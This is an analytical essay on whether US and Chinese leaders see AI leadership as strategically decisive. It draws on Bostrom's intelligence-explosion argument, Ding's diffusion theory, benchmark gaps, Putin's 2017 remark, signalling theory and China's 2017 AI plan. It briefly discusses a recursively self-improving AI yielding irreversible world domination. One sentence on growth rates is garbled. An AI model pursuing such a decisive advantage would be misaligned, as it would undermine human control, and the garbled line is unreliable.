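# Do US and Chinese leaders believe that leadership in AI is strategically decisive?

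## What it would mean to believe that AI leadership is decisive

Since about 2017, politicians in the United States and China have often described artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest whose winner will lead the world. Whether they believe this is hard to establish, partly because beliefs are private and partly because the usual word, "decisive", can mean several things. A politician who uses it may mean only that AI matters a great deal, as oil and steel did. Another may mean that the country ahead in AI will be richer and better armed for a generation, or that the first country to build a sufficiently capable AI system will have won permanently.

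### Three claims

The weak claim is that AI is one of several technologies that matter greatly to national power. A leader who believed this would want their country to be strong in AI, as in energy and biotechnology, and could justify research grants, scholarships and some protection for domestic firms. They could also sell advanced chips to a rival if the price were high enough. Nearly every politician who talks about AI accepts the weak claim, so evidence that a leader accepts it does little to show that they consider AI leadership decisive.

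The middle claim is that the country that leads in AI will lead economically and militarily for decades, as in the statement "Whoever leads in AI will set the terms for the next fifty years." Someone who believes this has reason to spend heavily and patiently on power stations, chip factories and technical training, and to limit what a rival may buy, even where those limits cost domestic companies money. But they have no reason to panic if a rival is six months ahead or behind, because the claim is about decades.

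According to the strong claim, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence gains an advantage that rivals cannot reverse. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, but this one is close to the wording in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

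Believing that AI leadership is decisive would justify almost any sacrifice to secure it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes racing for that lead, says the strategy would probably involve a US national project that first automates AI research and then uses the result to automate work on other technologies, including those that bring military superiority. Selling a rival the chips for its own project would make no sense, and delaying the US project by three months for a safety precaution would look like a very large sacrifice. But as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the case for a race also assumes that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A president who believed that AI leadership was decisive could still move slowly if convinced that China's leaders were not pursuing it.

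Any politician can easily say any of these sentences, so it is more useful to know what spending each belief would justify.

### Why the first inventor might win

The strong claim depends on the idea that the inventor of a technology keeps its lead. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". He uses it to mean a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A country could have the world's largest economy and best army for fifty years and still be far from having such a lead.

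*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, lays out step by step the reasoning for how a lead in software could become decisive. In this argument, an AI system becomes good enough to improve AI systems, including itself. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve further. Once the AI supplies much of the effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance stays low, progress accelerates into an "intelligence explosion", and whoever controls the system at that point pulls away from everyone else. The critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, which makes it hard to say whether recalcitrance is low.

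Theaster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length matters. Suppose two countries are six months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, but if it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* made this argument popular in Washington, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the military steps that Aschenbrenner expects to follow: superhuman hacking, much better missile defence, and eventually an advantage that would hold even against nuclear weapons.

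Most of the argument that AI leadership is decisive depends on rapid progress. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the online reading group on Bostrom's chapter that KatjaGrace (2014) introduced in *Superintelligence 7*. He agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. In his example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became what mattered most. Without rapid change, though, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional." *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about military strategy. If the gains from superintelligence came gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. Even with fast gains, the leader would have to turn capability into control before a nuclear-armed rival reacted, and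 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions whether cyberattacks would be sufficient and how the rival could retaliate.

A leader who holds the strong claim has to believe that AGI is possible and near enough to plan for, that progress will then become very fast, that rivals will be unable to copy it in time, and that the result will defeat their weapons. Few politicians have laid out these steps in public.

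### Why the best adopter might win

In the other account, inventing a technology matters less than adapting to it at scale. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why some states did this better than others. He argues against "leading sectors" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of that older view, that a great power has historically become the hegemon "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

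Ding's alternative concerns general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, as electricity does. In this account, a country gains power through diffusion, the spread of such a technology through its whole economy. Diffusion takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians.

Britain's Industrial Revolution is one of the book's main cases. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, summarises Ding's argument that most of the later growth in productivity, industrial production and income per head came from the mechanisation of many industries and the spread of the factory system. Ding finds that textiles accounted for only a small part of that growth, although cotton is commonly credited with making Britain the leading power. He accepts that cotton output soared after British inventors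 produced the spinning jenny and the water frame. If he is right about the sources of growth, a rival that had stolen the design of the water frame in its first year would have gained rather little.

The book also warns against inferring a technology's importance from policymakers' alarm. In the 1980s, Wellisz notes, the American policy establishment feared that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did lead in those industries, but its economy stagnated in the 1990s.

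For AI, Ding concludes that no country can monopolise the technology and that governments should worry less about holding the research frontier and more about training people to use it. He does not forecast a Chinese victory, and he argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies. In the review roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner criticised the argument as "an apolitical theory of great-power transitions". A believer in the strong claim could also reply that people had to improve the water frame, whereas AI might improve itself. Ding's cases are good evidence about technologies of the first kind but much weaker evidence about the second, and the two accounts disagree about which kind AI is.

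### The middle claim without AGI

The middle claim fits either account, which causes much of the confusion about what leaders believe. Someone who has never heard of an intelligence explosion, or who thinks it is a fantasy, can still expect AI to transform factories, laboratories and armies as electricity did, and expect the country that manages this best to dominate the century. Such a person will talk sincerely about "winning" AI, meaning that their country should adopt it more successfully than others do.

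In *Inside China's mind on AI*, an article for the news site Axios, VandeHei (2026) writes that both countries believe something close to the middle claim, that the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily. According to VandeHei, American thinking holds that the first nation to reach superintelligence wins everything, while Chinese officials concentrate on putting AI to use throughout the economy, with a goal of 90% by 2030. This is a journalist's summary, and "American thinking" could mean the views of a president or of a few technology executives. Still, it shows how two governments can agree that AI leadership is decisive while disagreeing about nearly everything that "decisive" implies.

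So if a leader talks about leading the world in AI but doesn't mention AGI, speed or an irreversible lead, the quotation supports the middle claim at most.

### Leading in what, and whose belief

Any claim about "leadership in AI" also has to specify what a country leads in. A country can lead in models, in the chips that run them, in adoption or in military use without leading in all four.

Chips matter because they supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The United States and its partners are well ahead in chips. VandeHei describes Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, as far behind the American company Nvidia. Washington defends this lead with export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The controls now cover more than hardware sales. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown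 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres outside China by requiring licences.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, and Chinese firms make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. VandeHei reads such figures as a structural advantage for China, which is hard to reconcile with Ding's view that the United States diffuses technology better. Both may be right about different industries. Military use is the hardest to judge from outside. The Chinese company DJI has over 70% of the global drone market, but that does not mean China leads in military AI.

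The leaders whose beliefs matter here are Donald Trump (president from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025), Joe Biden (president from 2021 to 2025), and Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012. "Leaders" also covers their senior officials, who can commit the state to a course of action, and the bodies that draft strategy. These bodies include the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in Washington, and the State Council (China's cabinet) and the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) in Beijing.

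Company executives and essayists do not count as leaders here, however often officials read them. The two groups are easy to confuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* states that "some key decision makers" take the pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage seriously, but two of the three authors it cites in support, Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, do not govern a country.

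Official texts pose a related problem because they serve purposes other than recording what someone thinks. At a Politburo study session, for example, China's top leaders hear experts on one subject and Xi sets out the official line. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the April 2025 session about AI, the analyst Paul Triolo says such meetings both inform the leaders and signal Xi's preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Another contributor, Kristy Loke, inferred from the same session that China thinks it can win the competition through adoption, without a race to AGI. She is interpreting the signal, and Xi's private view could differ.

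### Where the two countries' models stand

In late 2026 the United States leads in frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and its lead has grown since the summer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

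In July the US lead seemed to vanish when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the best public American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that US policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. On 9 October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) still put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

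On 27 October the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released a harder version of its index, with more private test questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. On the previous version, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) had been only 3 points. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place, scored 47, according to Qi Ruifeng's (祁瑞峰) *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are US large models ahead again?"). Much of the first jump in the gap came from the new test, since the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old one. The growth from 12 points to 18 since October is harder to attribute to the test, because the leading score rose by seven points in about six weeks and the best Chinese score by one.

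Qi, an AI entrepreneur, suspects that American laboratories have begun to benefit from AI that improves AI, which is the mechanism behind the strong claim. Qi acknowledges that the timing of model releases could also account for some of the difference.

Another explanation concerns the sources of Chinese capability. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide it into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A lag measured in months combines the two parts, so it cannot show how far China would fall behind if the American supply stopped. There are early signs that such losses would slow Chinese developers. People familiar with the matter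 told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that American companies' defences against distillation had helped to delay the Chinese developer Z.AI's next flagship model. They also said that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas.

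## Putin's 2017 remark and how far words reveal beliefs

Probably the best-known statement about AI and world power came from Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, rather than a US or Chinese leader. On 1 September 2017 he told an audience of schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The remark is a good case for examining how much a leader's words reveal about their beliefs, because few politicians have put the point more strongly and Russia has since had nine years to act on it.

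### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin met talented pupils at a careers forum in Yaroslavl, a city north-east of Moscow. RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017), an advance notice of the visit, lists the space corporation Roskosmos, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, among the employers who would advise them. The programme included a broadcast "open lesson" called Russia Focused on the Future, which lasted 45 minutes, according to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*. Besides AI, Putin discussed space, medicine and the human brain, according to TWZ's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*.

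The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), an English transcript republished by the newsletter Johnson's Russia List, contains only Putin's opening remarks, which don't mention AI. They do show what he wanted from the occasion. Putin told the children that some countries had larger populations than Russia and better technology, that competition is always strong, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He then urged them to choose a profession early. The Kremlin expected more than a million children to watch online.

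The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) reports that Putin spoke of AI's "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now" and said that the leader in the field would rule the world. He called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly, and said that if Russia had the know-how, it would share it with other countries. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender.

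Wang's *Putin*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that when Putin promised to share AI, he said Russia would do with it what it already does "with atomic and nuclear technology". Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad through Rosatom but keeps its warheads. If Putin meant the comparison exactly, he was offering to share much less than the promise suggests.

### What he said in English

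Most quotations of the sentence come from one of two translations, both of which Meyer (2017) used in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, for Fortune. RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster, translated it as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Associated Press version differs only in small words. GantNews carried another translation, which words the warning about monopoly more vividly, with Putin hoping to keep AI out of any single "pair of hands". QuoteWise's *Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler* gives a Russian original with the phrase *vlastelin mira*, "ruler" or "lord of the world". A quotation site is weak authority for exact words, but the news translations agree closely enough that the sentence is probably not a translator's exaggeration.

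The paraphrases are less reliable as evidence of what Putin said. The Associated Press story opens with the statement that whoever reaches "a breakthrough" in AI will come to dominate the world, but the word "breakthrough" appears in none of the story's quotations from Putin. The idea that a breakthrough would bring world domination is close to the strong claim, whereas a country can lead a field for decades without any single breakthrough.

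Putin's remarks as a whole fit the middle claim, stated in grand terms, better than the strong claim. The phrase "ruler of the world" gives the strong claim some support, and Meyer connected the warning about monopoly with the fear, shared by Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for competitors to catch up. But in the reports, Putin does not mention human-level AI, the speed of progress or an irreversible lead. His promise to share is also hard to square with the strong claim, since a government that expected permanent power from AI would be giving that power away. And an army could win a drone war with AI far short of superintelligence.

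Six weeks earlier, Putin had sounded even less enthusiastic about AI. In the Kremlin's *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017), a transcript dated 21 July, a student asks about biotechnology, and Putin makes only the weak claim, calling biotechnology a key area for the near future "along with digital technologies and artificial intelligence". EWDN adds that about three months before the open lesson he had taken an unexpected interest in Ethereum, a blockchain platform. His view of AI may have changed over the summer, but it seems more likely that he was praising whatever technology came up.

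### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists have long studied a version of this problem, in which one government must judge the intentions of another that it knows has reasons to mislead it. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) credits Jervis with the basic distinction. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis separated signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" from indices, behaviour that can't readily be faked because it demands too great a sacrifice or is too much a part of what the actor is.

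Researchers now usually distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that has little consequence for the speaker whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act requiring a sacrifice that someone without the belief would be unlikely to make. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries, explains that actors with good intentions and actors with bad ones could equally well do something that requires no sacrifice, so seeing it done doesn't help an observer tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to leaders who believe AI is decisive and leaders who don't.

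Jervis's older word, "index", suits beliefs about AI better than "signal" in one respect. Strictly speaking, a government sends a signal to convince somebody. A president who blocks chip sales to China mainly wants to keep the chips out of China, and anything the block reveals about the president's beliefs is a by-product. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly notes in a brief applying signalling theory to AI that not all signals are intentional.

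Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them at home if they break it. Leaders never bluff with either kind of signal in Fearon's mathematical model, but he noted that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to work in every real case, so even a costly signal is not proof of what a leader believes.

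Some speeches therefore put the speaker at risk. A president who promised voters that the country would build the first AGI by a certain date, and who expected to lose office for failing, would have a strong reason to follow through. Putin made no such promise in Yaroslavl. He said "if we become leaders", set no target, and faced no voters or parliament likely to punish him if Russia fell behind.

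Small costs may not help much either. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs fall due later, like the upkeep of a military base abroad, and reducible costs are paid at once but can be recovered if the signaller follows through. Quek tested in experiments how credible people find each type. For every type except reducible costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and only a high cost raised credibility. The experiments measured what observers find convincing, not what is true, but they suggest some caution about gestures such as a new advisory council or a strategy document with little funding.

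The money also has to be a real sacrifice. A $10 billion data centre that earns back its cost from ordinary customers is weak evidence of the strong claim, because someone who merely expected AI to be profitable would have built it too.

As Yarhi-Milo describes it, this approach advises ignoring cheap talk. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that this goes too far. In its model, a threatened state can build arms, find new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. A hostile statement may therefore provoke a response that the speaker would rather avoid. Because of this risk, cheap talk between adversaries can change what each thinks the other intends. Putin would have run such a risk if he had told Washington "we mean to dominate you with AI". He ran much less of one by telling Russian teenagers that AI is the future, particularly since he also promised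 to share it.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the belief's starting probability, how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a leader holds the strong claim, and the leader then gives a speech calling AI the key to world power. Suppose also that 90% of leaders who hold the strong claim would give such a speech, and that 60% of those who don't hold it would give it anyway, because it flatters engineers and helps with budgets. Out of 100 such leaders, 27 of the 30 believers and 42 of the 70 non-believers would give the speech. Believers would give 27 of those 69 speeches, so the observer should raise the estimate from 30% to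 about 39%.

Now suppose the leader instead does something expensive, which 50% of believers would do but only 10% of non-believers would. Then 15 of the 30 believers and seven of the 70 non-believers act, so the probability that a leader who acts is a believer is 15 out of 22, or about 68%.

The act is much better evidence of belief than the speech, even though believers are less likely to perform it, because only the ratio between the percentages for believers and non-believers matters. Believers are 1.5 times as likely as non-believers to give the speech (90% versus 60%) and 5 times as likely to perform the act (50% versus 10%).

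The table adds a few variations, all starting from 30%.

| What the leader does | Believers who would do it | Non-believers who would do it | Chance that the leader is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the speech to the general public | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Gives it to pupils choosing a career | 90% | 85% | 31% |
| Tells admirals in private that AI must take money from ships | 60% | 20% | 56% |
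| Takes the costly act | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Does not take the costly act | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| Never gives the speech at all | 10% | 40% | 10% |

How much leaders' words reveal about their beliefs depends heavily on the audience. Almost any president at a careers forum would tell the pupils that technology will shape the future, whatever the president privately thought of AI, so a speech there reveals little. The same words are stronger evidence when the audience doesn't want to hear them. Admirals who stand to lose ships if AI takes priority will argue, leak and lobby, and a leader who sees AI as one technology among several has little reason to put up with that.

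The last row assumes that 90% of believers talk this way, so a leader who never does is probably not a believer. But a leader who thought that AI would bring an irreversible advantage might keep quiet about it to avoid alarming rivals. For a secretive government, the share could be far lower than 90%, and silence would then be very weak evidence of disbelief.

Costly acts may not distinguish the strong claim from the middle claim, because people who hold the middle claim would also pay a lot to lead in AI. In the example, "non-believers" includes these people along with everyone else who rejects the strong claim. Suppose half of the 70% who are non-believers hold the middle claim and half accept neither claim. If holders of the middle claim are as likely to act as believers are, at 50%, the act raises the probability of the strong claim only to about 42%, while the probability that the leader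 holds one of the two claims rises to 90%. Expensive AI policies can therefore be excellent evidence that a leader takes AI leadership very seriously without showing whether the leader expects AGI to settle the matter for good.

### Why repetition adds little

Politicians repeat themselves, so ten speeches making the same claim should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Applying the ratio of 1.5 to each speech would raise the probability from 30% to 96%, which is absurd, because a politician could then prove anything by saying it often enough.

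The speeches are not independent evidence. Once a leader has used a line and the audience has applauded, speechwriters will use it again whether or not the leader believes it. Perhaps 95% of believers who have given the speech once would repeat it, and 90% of non-believers. The second speech then raises the probability that the leader believes the line from 39% to about 40%, and later ones add even less. Repetition is stronger evidence if something has changed in the meantime, for instance if the leader keeps saying the line after it has become embarrassing or damaging to say.

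### What Russia did next

Putin remained enthusiastic about AI in later statements. CNA (2020), a US research organisation, reported on his speech of 4 December 2020 at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the Russian bank Sber. In a published transcript, he calls AI the basis of humanity's next leap forward and compares its dangers with those of nuclear energy, which also depend on how people use it. By the reasoning above, an enthusiastic speech at an AI conference adds almost no evidence about his beliefs to that from the speech in Yaroslavl.

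In the Kremlin's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019), dated 10 October, Putin also approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. He ordered yearly progress reports and told the government to include funding for the strategy in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. A standing budget line is better evidence of belief than a speech, but how much better depends on its size and what Russia gave up to pay for it, and an instruction to budget shows neither. The decree came 25 months after the open lesson, which would be a reasonable pace for a government that thought in decades but looks slow for one that believed the first country to lead in AI would rule the world.

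The stated aim has since become more defensive. In November 2024 Putin spoke about "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under Russia's own control, at the Valdai Discussion Club, a foreign policy forum. The state quickly promoted his remarks in schools. According to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024), the education ministry changed its patriotic lessons in the middle of term so that older pupils could study them, the first time it had done this for a presidential speech.

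On 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey, Putin proposed a new version of the national strategy, to run until 2036, the newspaper Izvestia reported. According to the news site Infox, he said that life without AI will soon be impossible and that Russia's AI must be sovereign, partly because other countries' models are trained with foreign values. Sputnik International's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All* (2026) describes the goal as spreading AI through the whole economy and people's lives. These are the concerns of a country that wants to use AI widely without depending on others for it, and they are closer to Jeffrey Ding's account of diffusion than to a race for world rule.

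Putin has also changed his tone with young people. In August 2026 he warned teachers and students in Novosibirsk that AI could divide humanity into an intellectual elite and people who "just press buttons and don't think about anything", according to NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026).

The United States, not Russia, leads in AI, and its closest challengers are Chinese. The prediction about drones also looks wrong so far. In the war that Russia began in Ukraine in 2022, both sides have lost enormous numbers of drones and kept fighting.

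Russia's inaction does not show that Putin was insincere in 2017. Inaction counts against belief only if the leader was able to act, and Russia had a much smaller economy than the United States or China and, after 2022, much less access to advanced chips. A leader in that position might sincerely believe that AI will decide who rules the world, but see that it won't be his own country. He would then have good reason to warn against monopolies and speak in favor of sharing the technology. But a leader who thought AI was merely important, and who wanted clever teenagers to become engineers, would have said much the same. Russia's record, mostly its slow start, makes it a little less likely that Putin believed the strong claim, but it doesn't distinguish between the other possibilities.

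### How the remark spread

The sentence was reported much more widely than the rest of the lesson. Within days Musk replied on Twitter, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3", according to Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017). WIRED opened a story about a new global arms race with Putin's sentence. The extract in CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) describes him as giving "tips on planetary domination" by video link to 16,000 schools. On 4 September Meyer was already complaining that some excitable outlets had reported Putin as announcing that Russia would use AI to take over the world, which he had not done.

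By spring 2018, serious analyses commonly opened with the remark. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, begins with it and credits Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics". US commission reports later quoted it too.

Putin's remark was shortened as it was repeated. The opening of the 2018 article includes the opportunities and threats but ends the quotation at "ruler of the world", and WIRED's opening ends there too and omits the threats. Without the warning about monopoly and the promise to share, a speech that was partly a plea against domination reads like a declaration of intent. Jervis's work on perception helps explain why the short version was so easy to believe. In Snyder's summary, decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and they overestimate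 how far their opponents intend the harm they cause. An American analyst who already expected an AI arms race therefore had little reason to look up the rest of the speech.

### What it can show about Washington and Beijing

Putin's remark is not direct evidence of what American and Chinese leaders believe, because he would have said the same thing in Yaroslavl whatever Xi Jinping or Donald Trump thought about AI. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an observer who saw a 30% chance that Xi considered leadership in AI strategically decisive should stay at 30%. The same applies to Trump. The remark also can't have prompted China's national AI plan, which the State Council had already published that July.

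An American official who quotes Putin gives some evidence of their own beliefs, but less than one who makes the same claim in their own name. By quoting him, the official commits only to the view that a rival thinks this way, which is useful to tell a congressional committee deciding on a budget. The official may believe the strong claim or the weak one, or may have used the quotation only as an opening line.

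The remark could still have influenced what leaders believed. Trager's point that an adversary's words can change perceptions of its intentions applies even when listeners misjudge those words. A famous quotation from a hostile president makes it easier to assume that someone else is racing to AGI, and anyone can quote it without risk. An American leader who took it literally might have supported a race out of fear of what rivals believed, while privately doubting that AI would make anyone ruler of the world.

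## China's 2017 plan and Xi Jinping's later statements on AI

On 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It is probably still the fullest public account of why the Chinese government wants to lead in AI. The State Council addressed it to every province and central ministry, and set goals up to 2030.

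### The plan of July 2017

The State Council calls AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It says the main developed countries are rushing out AI strategies to gain control of the next round of technological competition. It argues that China must plan AI at the national level and "firmly seize the strategic initiative" because the country's security situation has become more complex.

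Besides international competition, the State Council has domestic reasons for wanting AI, which would apply even if no other country were developing it. It wants a new source of growth for a slowing economy, and better hospitals, courts and care for an ageing population. It also expects AI to help keep order by detecting changes in the public's thinking and mood.

The 2017 plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results, had far too few top researchers and was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It therefore set goals in three steps.

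| Year | Goal for technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | A world-leading level overall in theory, technology and uses | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

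The yuan figures are targets for the size of the industry, not a budget. The Chinese text of the plan gives no total for government spending. Under the plan, ministries are to draw fully on existing funds, with public money guiding investment that comes mainly from the market. By the standard of costly signals, the plan alone is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders believe AI leadership is strategically decisive. The targets were also fairly modest. The 2030 target for the core industry was little more than 1% of China's 2017 GDP of about 83 trillion yuan.

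China has passed these targets early. By September 2025 the core industry was worth over 900 billion yuan, according to industry ministry data cited by CCID, a think tank under the ministry. That is more than double the 2025 target. *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026) ("The outlook for AI in China"), a newspaper article, puts the expected total for the whole year at over 1.2 trillion yuan, above the 2030 target. Some of the growth could come from officials counting more companies as AI companies.

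The plan supports the middle claim. The State Council expects AI to create a new cycle of growth that brings "decades" of prosperity, and it links AI to national defence. The best evidence for the strong claim is the plan's stated aim of building a "first-mover advantage". The plan also lists, among dozens of research topics, mathematical theory for "general" AI (scholars dispute what the Chinese term means) and human–machine systems that think at least as well as people. But it does not mention a lead that rivals could never reverse. It gave China three years to catch up and another ten to reach the front, which makes sense only if a country that starts behind can overtake the leader.

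### The 2030 goal in Chinese

The plan's most quoted phrase is its goal of making China the 世界主要人工智能创新中心 (*shijie zhuyao rengong zhineng chuangxin zhongxin*) by 2030. DigiChina translates this as "the world's primary AI innovation center". *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in a Chinese trade magazine, uses "premier global AI innovation center". *China's AI Ambitions*, from the European Chamber, which lobbies for European businesses in China, describes the goal more strongly, as becoming "the dominant global player" in AI.

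The English summary on the State Council's website, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives a much weaker goal, which is to become "a global innovation center in this field". The Chinese phrase could refer to the one main centre or to one of several, because Chinese has no words for "the" and "a", and *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major".

The plan's account of international competition helps to settle the question. It also puts *shijie zhuyao* in front of "developed countries", where the phrase clearly covers more than one country, and DigiChina's translators wrote "the world's major developed countries". Translated the same way, the 2030 goal is to become "a major world centre of AI innovation". A detail listed under that goal also fits this reading, since the plan calls for China to have "important" influence in international AI research by 2030, which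 would be an oddly modest aim if China expected to be the field's only centre.

"A major centre" is therefore the better translation. It leaves room for other centres, so it is not evidence that the State Council expected a single winner. The plan is still ambitious, since the same paragraph calls for a world-leading level overall, and the details below it include occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

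### Plans as instructions

A Chinese plan is largely a set of orders. According to the text printed in Qiushi, the Party's main journal, Xi told senior officials in January 2026 that five-year plans turn the Party's positions into the will of the state, and that lower-level plans must obey higher-level ones. For the 2017 plan, the State Council told the ministries and provinces to divide up the tasks, name the units responsible, set timetables and assess progress every year.

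More detailed plans soon followed. The industry ministry issued a three-year action plan with what DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) calls "concrete metrics" for progress by 2020. The education authorities sent universities a plan that CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* describes as "written specifically to implement" the State Council's plan. The European Chamber observes that State Council papers tend to mobilise local governments and private companies quickly, although a national plan does not guarantee success.

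When Beijing calls a technology strategic, provincial governors learn which projects it is likely to approve and reward, and companies learn what to put in their grant applications. Both then have reasons to do more than Beijing asked. In the January speech, Xi complained that local governments blindly copy one another's plans and that each level of government raises the targets it receives. He also warned of a vicious circle in which "numbers produce officials and officials produce numbers". One result is that China has built too many data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) describes underused, idle centres across the country and a reported national plan to sell off the surplus computing power.

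The wording of a plan is therefore a poor guide to what its drafters believe. They may exaggerate to overcome inertia, or write cautiously because they know that the provinces will overreact. The 2017 plan also orders the media to publicise progress in AI until its healthy development becomes "a consensus of the whole society". Officials who held only the weak claim, but wanted 31 provincial governments to take AI seriously, could well have written "seize the strategic initiative". Beijing's decision to give these orders is better evidence than the phrase, because officials who work on AI have less time and money for other priorities.

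### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

According to *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), the Politburo holds a half-day study session nearly every month on a topic that Xi chooses. The first on AI took place in October 2018. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called AI a strategic technology and said that developing it faster was an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He also wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". His remarks resemble the 2017 plan and support the middle claim at most, since he was talking about an advantage in a continuing competition.

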